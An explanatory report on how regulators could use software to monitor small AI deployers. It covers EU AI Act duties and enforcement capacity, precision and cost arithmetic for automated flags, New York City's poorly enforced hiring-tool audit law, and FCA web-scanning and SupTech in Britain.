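# Automated oversight of small AI deployers: costs, coverage and errors

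## Why small AI deployers are costly to monitor

Automated oversight of AI deployers means using software, rather than inspectors' visits, to check whether deployers follow the rules on AI. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in a product, service or decision, often with a model that someone else built. The software may scan websites and apps, compare a firm's statements with outside records, monitor traffic through suppliers of models and computing power, or send test questions to a product and grade the answers.

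A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a regulator can follow each of them individually. In the European Union alone, hundreds of thousands of firms use those models or build products on them. Most are small, and no authority has the staff to inspect them one by one, which is why automated oversight has attracted interest. Software can examine all of these firms, but it makes mistakes, so people have to check its findings.

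### From compute provider to user

A six-person company might sell CV-screening software to shops without having trained its own model. It pays a model provider for access to a model through an API (the interface by which a customer's software calls the model), and adds its own instructions, a database and a web page. The model provider may rent its chips from a compute provider, a company that hires out the computing power others use to train and run models. A shop manager uses the software to sort job applications, and the results affect the applicants.

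No one in this chain sees all of it. The compute provider knows who pays and how much computation they use, but usually not what they use it for. The model provider can read the requests and replies but may not know that a reply decides who gets an interview. Only the software company and the shop know the purpose. If the software company downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, no model provider handles the requests at all.

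The EU's AI Act uses some of these words differently. A "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, while a "deployer" uses the system in professional work. The six-person company is therefore a provider in law and the shop a deployer, although both are deployers in the wider sense. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)* (2025) reviews the literature on how small organisations cope with AI rules. It lists the Act's other roles as importer, distributor, authorised representative and product manufacturer, and does not include firms that only rent out computing power.

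EU law defines a small or medium-sized enterprise as one with fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in turnover or up to €43 million in assets. Since July 2026 the AI Act has also given some relief to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. These thresholds measure a firm's size rather than its reach, so a six-person firm that sells the same screening tool to several thousand shops can still count as small.

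Counts of deployers are rough. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of firms with ten or more staff used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. There are roughly 1.5 million firms of that size, so about 300,000 are deployers, not counting businesses with fewer than ten staff. The number running a system with serious legal duties attached is harder to estimate because private deployers, unlike public authorities, have no general duty to register their use of such a system.

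### Duties and dates under the AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control data quality, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. They must also run a quality management system, put the AI system through a conformity assessment, and register it in an EU database.

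Deployers of high-risk systems have a shorter list of duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* summarises. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. They must also tell workers when a system is in use at their workplace, and individuals when AI helps to decide their cases.

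Few duties apply to AI systems below the high-risk class. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. No duties apply specifically to spam filters, though all providers and deployers must take some steps to support their staff's understanding of AI.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Lawmakers mainly cited delays with technical standards and national authorities.

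| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the bans; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generators already on the market before August; a new ban on nudification apps |
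| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, hiring among them |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An exemption for older systems complicates inspection. Outside the public sector, a high-risk system already on the market when these rules take effect for its category is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same exemption applies to later copies of the same type and model, so an inspector may have to start by establishing when the first copy went on sale.

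The missing standards affect inspectors as well as firms. A firm that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding rule. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that one such standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. Until they are published, officials have to judge each system against the Act's general wording.

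### Who does the checking

National authorities supervise most small deployers. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it also supervises systems from the same provider as the underlying model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The July amendment extends this to companies in the same group and their own deployers. National authorities supervise all other deployers except the EU's own institutions, which have a separate supervisor.

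Most of the staffing figures in the press concern the AI Office. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to the office to monitor companies from new firms to giants such as OpenAI. But Soares' (2026) *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The office then had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for those two units and puts the expected growth at about 40 posts during 2027.

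Few of these people are likely to look at a six-person company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning and research group, told Soares that only about 35 staff work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to general-purpose model providers on 24 August. Even this narrower work may need more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

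Market surveillance authorities, the main bodies at national level, check products on the market. They can demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections, and impose penalties. The European Commission also lists remote monitoring among their powers, which gives automated methods a legal basis.

Many member states were slow to name these authorities, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline, with draft plans that split market surveillance among several bodies. By March 2026 only eight states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Denmark still had no national supervisor on 6 August 2026, four days after enforcement began, B.T.'s *EU-regler for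 kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires governments to report every two years on these authorities' money and staff, and on whether both are adequate.

### Why a small firm costs about as much to inspect as a large one

Most of the work in an inspection is the same for a small firm as for a large one. The inspector has to find the firm, establish its legal role and the risk class of its system, obtain and read the documents, test the system, hear the firm's answer and write a decision. Marino and Lane (2026) explain in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that any check against the AI Act must cover the system's intended use, whether it is open source, how its maker governs the data, how people oversee it and how accurate it is. An inspector needs these facts for a firm of any size.

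Some steps may even take longer at the small firm, because a start-up may have nobody to keep a file ready, as a bank's compliance department does. The start-up also cannot answer questions about a model that it only rents. *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability* describes this as a structural asymmetry in which firms further down the chain carry legal duties without comparable access to the system's architecture, its training data or the reasons for its design. The inspector then has to go to the model provider as well. A large company may run fifty systems and so cost more to monitor in total, but the cost per system stays roughly level.

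But forty hours spent on the CV-screening company bear on only one product, while the same time spent on a model provider bears on every product that uses the model. A regulator with few staff therefore has good reason to follow Touzet's advice, and the many small deployers then go unchecked. Inspection results also go out of date quickly. Marino and Lane point out that AI systems now change so often, through software updates and new data, that a system has probably changed by the time a human assessor finishes with it.

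### What automated monitoring costs

The monitoring cost is what the overseer spends to find out whether firms obey the rules. For an automated scheme it has two parts, and a full account adds the damage done by mistakes:

**total cost = scanning cost × firms + review cost × flags + cost of errors**

A flag is an automated signal that a firm may be in breach, before anyone has checked it. Scanning one more firm costs little once the software exists, so the first term can stay small even for a very large population. The second term is human time, which grows with the number of flags. The third covers breaches the software misses (false negatives) and flags on compliant firms (false positives). Marino and Lane use these words the other way round because their software looks for compliance, so their false positive is a firm in breach that the software marks as compliant.

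How many flags turn out to be real depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of firms in breach. Let *s* be the share of breaches that the software catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of law-abiding firms that it flags. Among *N* firms, *psN* then receive a correct flag and *(1 − p)fN* a mistaken one. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

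**precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)**

Suppose a country has 100,000 deployers and 2% of them are in breach. Monitoring software catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant firms. It therefore flags 1,800 of the 2,000 firms in breach, missing 200, and also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 compliant firms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,800 out of 6,700, or 27%. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 49 compliant firms for every firm in breach.

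The scan still saves a lot of labour. If a reviewer needs four hours per flag, the 6,700 flags take 26,800 hours, or about 16 staff-years at 1,700 hours each. A 40-hour inspection of every firm would take about 2,350 staff-years. If the authority used those 16 staff-years to inspect firms at random, it would reach 670 firms and could expect to find about 13 breaches, compared with 1,800 from the scan.

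The comparison assumes that confirming a flag takes four hours. If it takes a full 40-hour inspection instead, the total rises to about 158 staff-years, still a fifteenth of the time needed to inspect every firm. Precision is more sensitive to the assumptions, as the following variations on the same 100,000 firms show.

| Base rate | Breaches caught | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Staff-years of review |
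|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 16 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% | 13 |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 32 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% | 7 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1,200 | 980 | 55% | 5 |

Lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% more than doubles precision, even if the stricter setting misses 40% of breaches. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed breach does.

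Repeated scans make false flags a bigger problem for compliant firms. AI systems change, so an authority would want to scan more than once a year. If it scans monthly, and each scan has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant firm, that firm has a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. If the errors instead come from a lasting feature of the firm, such as an unusual website, the scans will wrongly flag the same 5% of compliant firms every month.

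An authority will seldom know *s* and *f* well, partly because both rates vary by duty. Software can detect from outside whether a chatbot announces that it is AI, but it would catch almost no violations of duties it can't observe, such as a shop's duty to keep its logs for six months or put a competent person in charge. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that large audits of deployed systems need automated filtering to pick out the relevant data, and that this filtering adds errors.

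They also recall a case in which the facts were available but the verdict depended on the definition of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, produced different false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and called this discriminatory. The developer replied that the tool met a different definition, calibration across groups. When people dispute the rule itself in this way, they have no agreed count of breaches from which to calculate *p*, *s* or *f*.

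False flags also take up firms' time. If a firm needs ten hours to answer each one, the 4,900 in the example take 49,000 hours, nearly twice the time that the authority spends on review, and none of it appears in the authority's budget. An authority can save its own time by penalising firms based on a flag alone, but this denies them due process: notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an independent decision.

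### Detection, penalties and the cost of complying

Compliance cost is a separate expense that covers what the regulated firm spends to obey the rules and to show that it does. Marino and Lane cite one estimate that complying with the AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that puts compliance as high as €400,000 for some types of system. They expect firms to reduce these costs by automating compliance.

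The July 2026 amendment was largely an attempt to reduce these costs. Small firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and all small and medium-sized providers may now use a simpler quality management system. Providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk, even though it falls under a listed use, have fewer details to enter in the EU database. They must still keep their assessment and provide it on request. Having fewer details in the database can raise the cost of monitoring, because software can only match records that exist and officials must request any missing details they need in writing.

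Whether a firm pays to comply depends partly on what happens if it does not. In the standard model, set out by the economist Gary Becker in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment, discounted by the chance of receiving it. For a firm that cares only about money, breaking the rule is profitable whenever the compliance cost it avoids exceeds the probability of detection times the fine. Becker also concluded that a state can save by checking rarely and fining heavily, because catching offenders uses up resources while a fine only transfers money.

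An authority can save only so much on inspections by charging small firms higher fines, because the AI Act caps the fines. For most breaches by small and medium-sized firms, the cap is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. If the CV-screening company turns over €2 million a year, it risks at most €60,000. Suppose that its system cost €100,000 and that compliance would add 17%, or €17,000. If the authority inspects 670 of 100,000 firms at random each year, the company has a 0.67% chance of a visit and an expected fine of about €400, so it saves money by ignoring the rules. To make the expected fine match the cost of compliance without more inspections, the authority would need to charge about €2.5 million, which is more than the company's annual turnover. The scan in the earlier example uses the same staff and raises the chance of detection to 90% and the expected fine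 to €54,000.

That calculation uses the maximum fine, but the amended Act requires member states to consider a small firm's economic viability when they set penalties. If the fine were €10,000, the breach would cost less than compliance even if detection were certain. An order to correct the product or withdraw it from the market may then be a stronger deterrent, since it can force a company with only one product to close.

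Firms can also respond to a scan by learning to pass it. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently under emissions testing than on the road. Such evasion lowers *s*. A scan can also lower *p* by deterring breaches. If it persuades three quarters of the firms in breach to comply, the base rate in the example falls from 2% to 0.5%. Precision then drops from 27% to 8%, while the number of false flags rises slightly, from 4,900 to 4,975. An authority that judged its software by precision alone would conclude that the software had got worse.

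## New York City's hiring-tool law, enforced by hand

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which regulates the software employers use to screen job applicants. The law applies to ordinary employers, most of whom rent the software from vendors. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it through complaints and manual review, without automated monitoring. The results give a baseline for judging automated methods.

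### What employers have to do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to assess candidates for a job or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. It applies only if the job is at an office in the city, at least part of the time, or is a remote job attached to one, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

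An employer that uses such a tool has three duties. It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It must publish a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool on them, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The vendor has no duties, so if the CV-screening company described earlier had customers in New York, the shops using its tool would be responsible for the audit.

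The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same role. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

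American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 complies with this law by publishing that result. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting, so the real exposure is unclear.

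### Employers judge their own coverage

Under the agency's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Two shops can use the same screening software and have different legal duties. The law covers a shop that interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, but not one whose manager reads every CV and treats the score as a minor factor. Neither shop's website would show the difference, and the second shop's manager may start relying on the scores in a busy week. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and there is no formal procedure in the law for challenging their decision.

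Wright and colleagues tried to measure compliance with the law in the autumn of 2023. They trained 155 Cornell students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Only 18 employers (5%) had published an audit, 13 (3%) had published a notice to candidates, and 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

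These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool falls outside it. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit but keep the results private or have posted them where nobody can find them. Employers can also send notices by email or post, where researchers would not see them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is in breach. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance without knowing how many employers the law covers.

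The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, because of the law. That may be what the city wanted, but an outsider could not distinguish it from a breach.

Some employers have a reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which may cost far more than a city penalty. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected did. This gap is consistent with employers withholding bad results but doesn't prove that they do. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found at least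 one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%.

### Two complaints and 32 reviews

Rejected applicants have difficulty reporting breaches because the agency asks them for the name and type of the tool, which they can rarely see. The law also gives them no right to sue an employer themselves.

The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective" in a report published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached the agency. A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the figure as 9 of 12 calls and reports two genuine complaints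 in two years. Timko and Schmidt, writing for a consultancy that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

Agency staff manually checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. If all 17 were real and included the one the agency found, the agency caught about 6% of them. DLA Piper notes that the agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and access to the city's technology office but used neither, so a lack of staff does not fully explain the difference.

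The choice of companies also limited the review. The agency took the 32 names from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the reviewers could not have found an employer that used a covered tool but published no audit.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had to rely mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But it had received only two complaints and reviewed only employers that had published, so it would have had little evidence of non-compliance whatever the true rate. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use more interviews and tool demonstrations. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to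 set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

Accounts differ on whether the agency may look for breaches on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the agency may enforce the law proactively but rarely does.

### New staff and new units in 2026

The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, and Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that it will use analytics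 in wage enforcement. Levine's AI strategy relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

New York State Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety practices of companies that develop the most advanced models. The other laws listed in StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) deal with chatbots and intimate images. Local Law 144 is not on the list, so it is not clear that the unit will add anyone to check hiring tools.

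### What a crawler could check

A crawler, a program that visits web pages and collects their contents, could fetch every employer's careers page each week, pick out documents that look like bias audits, and extract their tables. Software could then check that each audit is less than a year old, that the page gives the tool's date of first use, and that each selection rate equals the number selected divided by the number who applied.

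A weekly crawler would save a lot of searching. Wright and colleagues' students ran up to 620 searches, taking at most about 310 hours, and the study ended with 18 audits. Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year collecting 116 audits in 44 reports. They also found that some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. A crawler would keep a copy of both.

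Audit reports are hard to recognise. The students had instructions to save anything that might count, and only 31% of the records they took for audit reports were audit reports. Large employers also publish privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits, which look similar. Some of the supposed notices to candidates were statements that the employer did not use such tools. To extract the figures, Gerchick and colleagues used table-reading software, but it failed on some layouts, so they typed in those tables by hand and checked every entry. A current language model would probably handle the layouts better, but anyone planning to rely on one would first need to measure its error rate on these documents.

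The checks would raise many flags, some of them easy to confirm. Gerchick and colleagues could not find a date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires one. They also found an impact ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate. Most of these cases arose because auditors differed on which groups to include in the comparison. For example, an auditor might exclude a very small group when choosing the comparison group but still report its ratio. If 60% of the small group advanced and 50% of the comparison group did, the small group's ratio is 1.2. Software can reliably detect such a ratio, but an official has to decide whether the auditor broke the rule.

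Some audits used applicant scores produced by a random-number function, and checking the table's arithmetic would not reveal this or other weaknesses. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, which can also change the result. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, suppose that the tool also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Using such deliberately extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

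### What a crawler could not see

All these checks need a published audit. For the employers that have none, a crawler would face the same uncertainty as the students. Let *u* be the share of employers that use a covered tool and *v* the share that publish an audit. If the crawler flags every employer without an audit, finds every audit that exists, and only covered employers publish, then:

**precision = (u − v) / (1 − v)**

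Suppose it visits 10,000 employers and finds audits at 5% of them, the rate in Wright and colleagues' sample. It flags the other 9,500, whatever the value of *u*.

| Employers using a covered tool | Flags | Real breaches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 25% | 9,500 | 2,000 | 21% |
| 50% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 47% |

The agency would see the same 9,500 flags in each case and could not tell which row applied. Reviewing them at four hours each would take 38,000 hours, or about 22 staff-years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a reviewer who only reads the website learns no more than the crawler did. To find out how much weight a manager gives to a score, someone has to interview the manager or watch the tool in use.

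Detecting the software would narrow the search only a little. Gerchick and colleagues cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software, but they found audits for about 2%. A crawler might recognise a vendor's application form on a careers page, but vendors also sell tools that schedule interviews or summarise CVs, and the form would not show which functions the employer had switched on. Submitting fictitious applications could reveal how a tool scores people but not how the employer uses the scores.

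### Legal changes that would make breaches visible

Registration would remove much of the searching for audits. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the agency, which would publish them in one place. They also want audits to be machine-readable and to include the tool's version and date of first use. A register of audits would still miss employers that consider themselves exempt, since they would have nothing to file. To find them, the city would have to require a yes-or-no declaration from every employer above a certain size. Software could then detect employers that broke the rule by not answering, and a "no" would give inspectors a specific statement to check.

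New York State is already setting up a register for a much smaller group, the large developers of frontier models. They must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A bill more relevant to hiring would make private employers report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. Its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it in August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

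Vendors know who their customers are, so their reports could be used to check the declarations. Tax authorities already use this kind of third-party reporting. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 22 vendors in their whole collection, so a small number of reports might cover many employers. However, Wright and colleagues point out that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere. The state might have to require the reports, or the city could try to bar employers from using tools whose vendors do not report.

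A customer list would still not show how heavily each employer relies on the scores, so the test for whether the law applies would also have to change. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This test leaves less room for judgement but covers more employers. The shop whose manager barely looks at the scores would also have to pay for an annual audit.

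With vendor reports and the simpler test, software could find missing audits by comparing vendors' customer lists with the audits filed. If vendors reported 1,000 customers using scoring tools for New York jobs and 500 of them had filed audits, the software would flag the other 500. Most of those flags would probably be real breaches, and the rest would be errors, such as a company that had filed under a different name. The agency could clear up many of these errors by writing to employers before penalizing them. When Wright and colleagues asked employers for corrections, two employers supplied audits that the students had missed. Vendors' lists would not include tools that employers build themselves, so the agency would still depend on employers to declare those.

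## Financial supervision in Britain and Brazil

Financial supervisors start from a better position than New York's agency, which had no list of the employers its hiring law covered. A bank or investment adviser generally needs a licence to do business, and licensed firms send their supervisor regular reports in a standard format. Many supervisors now use software to analyse these reports, and some also scan the web for unlicensed firms. Britain's regulator publishes figures on how much of this work it does, but a study from Brazil gives better evidence on whether such work changes what firms do.

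### SupTech and its spread

SupTech, short for supervisory technology, is a supervisor's use of new data and AI tools in its own work. According to *Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), the Monetary Authority of Singapore coined the term in 2017 for a programme meant to improve supervision and reduce the burden on firms. The usual definition, from Dirk Broeders and Jermy Prenio (2018), is supervisory agencies' use of innovative technology to support supervision.

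Gambacorta and colleagues call only modern tools innovative, such as those that use machine learning and big data. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, also include the financial ratios that supervisors began using in the 1990s to follow banks between inspections. Their recent examples include a Federal Reserve tool that analyses hundreds of variables from banks' financial statements. The central banks of Italy and Thailand have software that analyses the minutes of board meetings, and the Bank of Spain's software searches credit files for loans that banks may have wrongly classed as sound.

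By 2024, 171 financial authorities in 107 countries reported having SupTech tools in live use, up from 54 authorities in 2022. Only a few have reported that the tools are integral to their supervision, according to Gambacorta and colleagues. An authority typically tests an idea, builds a prototype and then puts the tool into use. Early on, it may find that the data do not exist or that it cannot legally use them. Later, the main obstacles are poor data, tight budgets and too few skilled staff.

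Gambacorta and colleagues also analysed a survey of 112 authorities in 97 countries. Those with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data governance and SupTech used about 20 more tools on average than those without. The strategies may not explain the whole difference, because an authority with money and support from its leaders is more likely to have both a strategy and more tools. The number of tools in use was most strongly linked to having a dedicated SupTech unit. The national authorities that enforce the AI Act will need time to build such units, and governments have only recently named some of these authorities.

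### From web scan to takedown in Britain

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom. A firm that promotes investments to the public generally needs either the FCA's authorisation or an authorised firm's approval of the promotion. The FCA therefore deals with two kinds of illegal promotion: misleading advertisements by authorised firms, and offers from unauthorised firms, many of which are scams. It keeps a public register of authorised firms.

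The FCA pays a contractor, Incopro, to scan the web for scams. The contract is worth £295,946 and runs from June 2025 to May 2027, according to an award notice on the government's procurement site (Contracts Finder, 2025). Incopro is to use its software to look for websites, telephone numbers and social media accounts that illegally promote investments to UK consumers, and to help take them down.

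A flag from such a scan still needs checking. Looking up the firm on the register takes minutes, but some cases need more work. Scammers often copy the name and registration number of a real firm, so a match on the register does not prove that the website is genuine. The law also exempts some promotions, such as certain offers to wealthy investors, and a foreign website may not be aimed at British consumers. The contract notice does not specify who makes these checks or how long they take.

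If the FCA concludes that a firm is operating without permission, it can add the firm to its public Warning List and ask web hosts and social media platforms to remove the firm's material. It issued 2,329 such warnings in 2025, up from 2,240 in 2024 (FCA, 2026). In June 2025, it made 650 takedown requests during a week of action by nine regulators against people who illegally promote investments on social media. In 2024, FCA action led to more than 1,600 websites being suspended, removed or blocked.

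Authorised firms are easier to deal with because the FCA knows who they are and can contact them. The FCA reports that its interventions led authorised firms to amend or withdraw almost 20,000 promotions in 2024, compared with fewer than 600 in 2021. It partly credits new technology for finding problems earlier and on a larger scale. The Incopro contract cannot have contributed to the 2024 figure because it began in 2025 and targets investment scams.

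The scanning is cheap, at about £148,000 a year if the contract's cost is spread evenly. If the scan had prompted every warning issued in a year like 2025, the fee would come to about £64 per warning. The true cost per warning must be higher, because the FCA also learns about scams from the public and pays its own staff to investigate them.

### Missing error rates

None of these counts gives an error rate. Calculating precision would require the FCA to publish how many flags its staff rejected as well as how many they acted on. To estimate how many illegal promotions the software misses, the FCA would need to search a random sample of websites thoroughly and compare the results with the software's.

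The thirtyfold rise in amended and withdrawn promotions is also hard to interpret. The FCA may have become better at finding breaches, firms may have committed more of them, or both. A firm that repeats one misleading sentence across 200 advertisements could add 200 to the total. The count of website removals has a similar problem, since a scammer can put the same page up at a new address.

The FCA estimates that its work delivered £5.6 billion in benefits over the year, but that figure covers all its activities, from insurance pricing to criminal prosecutions. It also says that warning messages about firms helped protect an average of 694 consumers a week after an advertising campaign in early 2026. Some of those people might have avoided the firms without a warning, so the number who would otherwise have lost money is unknown.

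The FCA also reports that AI has cut the time staff need to handle "simpler cases" from up to four hours to about six minutes on average. The typical saving is probably less than the fortyfold these figures suggest, because four hours is a maximum and six minutes is an average. The FCA does not say what counts as a simpler case or whether the faster process leads to more mistakes.

Even so, a saving of this kind would matter for an AI regulator. In the earlier example, staff spent four hours on each of 6,700 flags, a total of about 16 staff-years. If 70% of those flags took six minutes each, the total would fall to about five staff-years. The other 2,010 flags would then take 94% of the reviewers' time, so automating the simple cases further would save very little.

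An authorised firm that the FCA wrongly accuses can usually challenge a formal decision before the Upper Tribunal, an independent court. An unauthorised business wrongly placed on the Warning List can complain to the FCA and then to an independent commissioner, or ask a court for judicial review. The warning can remain public in the meantime, so a legitimate small business could lose many of its customers.

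### The Mills Review and supervision by AI agents

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *The Mills Review* of AI in consumer finance, by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors (Mills, 2026). The review recommends that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents carry out much of the routine supervisory work. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions towards a goal.

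Supervision now relies heavily on documents and periodic reviews. A firm works out what the rules require, gathers evidence and submits a report. A supervisor then reads it and asks further questions. Under Mills' proposal, agents would sort the submissions, compare the evidence with the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and track unresolved issues. A firm's own agents might eventually answer some of the questions.

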